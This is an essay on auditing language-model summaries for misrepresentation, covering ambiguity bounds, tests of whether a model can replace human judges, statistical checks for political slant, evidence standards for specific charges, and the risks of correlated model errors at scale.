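A corrected rate has no clear meaning when an answer has two fair readings and the source supports only one. Nakamura and colleagues propose leaving such cases open. Judges mark the ambiguous texts, and the researchers calculate the total twice, counting all of those texts first as "no" and then as "yes". If judges clearly flag 12 of 100 answers and find another 12 ambiguous, the flag rate is between 12% and 24%. Averaging the judges' votes might give 18%, but that figure would depend on which readings the hired judges happened to favour.

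Reviewing every text for ambiguity would be slow, so the method uses the rate of disagreement among models as a first guess at the share of ambiguous texts, then corrects it with a random sample that people have read. Suppose models disagree on 10% of all texts and 9% of the sample, but people find 12% of the sample ambiguous. The models' figure for the sample is 3 points too low, so the method adds 3 points to the 10% and estimates that 13% of all texts are ambiguous.

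Nakamura and colleagues applied this to speeches at the United Nations. They asked how strongly permanent members of the Security Council and small island states tend to present climate change as a security issue. They judged 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. Ordinary statistical methods gave fairly precise estimates, but labelling the ambiguous passages in other defensible ways could turn a positive relationship into a negative one.

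They recommend calling a text ambiguous whenever a defensible alternative remains, because an unnecessary "ambiguous" label only widens the range, while missing a real ambiguity makes it too narrow. In an audit, a company could abuse this advice by persuading judges to call every awkward answer ambiguous, which would reduce the lower bound to zero. Judges should therefore have to write out the second reading and identify the words that support it.

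### Whether a model can replace a human judge

Collecting several human readings of every answer is expensive, so auditors often want a model to do the judging. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a way to decide whether it can. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the model labels them too. The test then works as follows:

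1. Leave out one person and compare both that person's labels and the model's with the labels of everyone else.
2. Count how often the model matches the others at least as well as the omitted person does, and how often the omitted person matches them at least as well as the model does.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because human labels cost more, and test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the result.
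4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowd workers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts, so a model can pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain instructions, none passed on the summaries from SummEval. When they tested SummEval's four qualities separately, most of the models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on fluency and on consistency with the source. Two models passed on the combined ratings after seeing four worked examples. These models are old, but the results show that a model can judge summaries well in general and still judge faithfulness poorly.

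The SummEval results also show a weakness in the comparison. Mistral 7B had the best average score against the human raters, although its ratings correlated with theirs at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues attribute this kind of result partly to unevenly distributed ratings. If nearly every summary deserves a high mark for faithfulness, a judge that gives everything a high mark will usually be close to the human raters. They suggest adjusting for uneven labels, and any test of faithfulness judges should do so.

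The original test requires the same people to label all the items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws small panels of human labels, replaces one label per item with the model's, and measures how agreement changes. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 for the human panel may fall to 0.56 for the mixed panel. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, and in 47% when each used its best prompt.

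Both tests are scored by agreement with human annotators, so a model that shares the annotators' misreadings will still pass. Neither test checks whether the model's disagreements with the human labels favour one side.

### Slant inside the human range

A model can be slanted even if each of its readings is one that a careful person might give. Suppose a model and a panel of people place the same 100 passages on a left-right scale from 0 to 10. For each passage, the auditor subtracts the panel's average from the model's number. The differences have a mean of 0.5 points and a standard deviation of 1.5, so the model places passages half a point to the right of the panel on average. Nobody could reasonably call half a point on a single passage a misrepresentation. But the standard error of the mean is 1.5/√100, or 0.15, so the average shift is 3.3 standard errors from zero. If the model had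 no slant relative to the panel, chance would produce a shift this large in about one audit in a thousand.

The 100 passages have to be independent. If they all come from one manifesto, one misunderstanding of the party's vocabulary could affect many of the differences in the same way. With a correlation of only 0.05 between the differences, 100 passages carry as much information as 17 independent ones, and the shift falls to 1.4 standard errors. An auditor should therefore draw passages from many documents and subjects.

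A shift to the right also doesn't prove political bias, since the model may just use the rating scale differently, as experts from different countries do. A better test compares the model's average shift on left-wing parties' texts with its average shift on right-wing parties' texts. This takes more data, because with 50 passages from each side, a half-point gap is only 1.7 standard errors. The auditor would need 200 from each side to get back to 3.3. Even then, the result only describes the model relative to the panel, so if the panelists have similar politics, the slant could be theirs.

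The same reasoning works for yes-or-no labels. If a model gets 20 party positions wrong and 16 of the errors move the party to the right, a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 1% of the time. The parties' true positions may leave more room for errors in one direction, so the auditor should check which way people err on the same questions.

### Evidence for a single charge

An accusation usually concerns a single answer rather than the many that a flag rate describes. Lewis and Torgerson show why this matters with a herd of 118 cattle in a part of England where bovine tuberculosis is rare. After one animal tests positive, the others get a second kind of test, which detects 91% of infections and clears 96.5% of healthy animals. An animal that tests positive on this second test still has only about a 20% chance of being infected, because healthy animals so outnumber infected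 ones that most positive results are false alarms.

A second judge can make a flag much more reliable. If judges flag 20% of answers and agree on 85%, a flag from one judge is right 65% of the time, assuming judges are equally likely to flag a faithful answer and to miss an unfaithful one. If another judge independently flags the same answer, the chance that it is unfaithful rises to 95%. This only works if the second judge doesn't know the first verdict or which system wrote the answer. For political texts, it is also best to hide the party's name where possible.

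Only some charges of misrepresentation need a second reader, because agreement depends heavily on what readers are looking for, as Nakamura and colleagues found with negative campaigning and emotive rhetoric. The kind of charge should therefore determine the evidence required to support it. The table proposes a standard for each of five common charges. These standards are a judgement based on the evidence about coders and judges, since none of the studies measured agreement for all five.

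| Charge | Evidence that should suffice | Blind second readings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | A search of the whole source that doesn't find the words | Only if the quotation is translated or edited |
| Wrong figure | Both figures, with their units, dates and what they count | Only for disputes about rounding or about which figure applies |
| Dropped qualification | The missing passage, and a false belief that readers form without it | Needed, from people who have read only the summary |
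| Wrong stance | Readers of the source rarely or never choose the stance that the summary reports | Needed, preferably from ten or more people |
| Wrong place on a scale | A placement far outside the readers' answers, or a shift across many texts | Always needed |

Invented quotations are the easiest kind of misrepresentation to prove, because a critic only has to show that the quoted words aren't in the source. The critic should first check that the page hasn't changed since the model read it. Translated quotations need a second reader who knows both languages, because several translations can be correct.

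Someone who alleges a *wrong figure* should check what the number measures. If unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, a summary can correctly say that it rose by one percentage point or by 25%. A summary that gives the new rate as 6% is wrong, and more readers aren't needed to establish that.

A *dropped qualification* is harder to judge, because every summary leaves things out. Suppose a manifesto promises to cut a tax once the budget is balanced, and a summary reports only the promise to cut the tax. Critics should ask people who have read only the summary whether the party would cut the tax while running a deficit. If many say yes, the omission has misled them, but it matters less if they assume that the promise depends on the state of the budget.

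The number of readers matters when judging whether a model has misrepresented a *stance*. Suppose a manifesto asks for "controlled" immigration and a model reports that the party wants fewer immigrants. If four of ten blind readers interpret the manifesto as the model did, the charge of misrepresentation fails, although the model should have mentioned the ambiguity. If none of the ten do, the charge is strong, because a reading shared by 26% of all readers would be missing from a group of ten only about 5% of the time. Five readers provide much weaker evidence, because even a reading shared by 45% of all readers would be missing from a group of five about 5% of the time.

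A *placement on a scale* is the weakest basis for claiming that a model misrepresented a single text. If readers' answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, a model that differs from their average by one point is well within the normal range. A difference of three or more points deserves investigation if the readers form one group. If they split into two camps, as experts did over the Front National's economic policy, the critic should compare the model with each camp. Smaller differences count as evidence only when they form a pattern across many texts.

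### Carelessness and scale

A disagreement baseline describes how uncertain a verdict is, not how many errors users should tolerate. Critics may object that comparing models with people excuses carelessness, since a company could cite frequent disagreement among human readers to call every mistake by its model a matter of interpretation. But an invented quotation is unacceptable in any answer, even if two judges disagree about 15% of them. A model's mistakes also aren't excused because people make the same ones. If reporters and a model both give wrong figures in 3% of their articles, both need to improve.

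The baseline also has to come from careful readers. Hurried crowd workers with a vague codebook will disagree about almost anything, and a company could use their disagreement to defend a very poor model. Auditors should first apply the remedies known to reduce disagreement, and count only what remains as doubt about the verdict. A company that claims the source is ambiguous should have to find blind readers who interpret it as the model did.

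The objection about scale is stronger. Suppose that 1,000 journalists each have a 5% chance of misreading a report. If they work independently, about 50 will get it wrong, and readers can compare their articles with the 950 correct ones. A model that misreads 5% of reports may give the same wrong answer to nearly everyone who asks about one of the reports it misreads, so people have fewer chances to notice the mistake.

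Consulting a second model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found about as much correlation between models from different developers as between models from the same one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, since a surprising event makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

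Scale makes a model's errors more harmful, but it doesn't make a doubtful accusation of misrepresentation more likely to be true. It is a reason to test common questions individually, repeat them in different words and look for slant, since a half-point shift that would hardly matter in one journalist's work can affect millions of readers. Scale also changes what a model should do with ambiguous sources. If 60% of careful readers understand a sentence one way and 40% another, human reporters as a group will pass on both readings. A model that always picks the more popular reading will hide the other from all of its users, even though each answer is defensible on its own. It can avoid this by reporting that the source is unclear.
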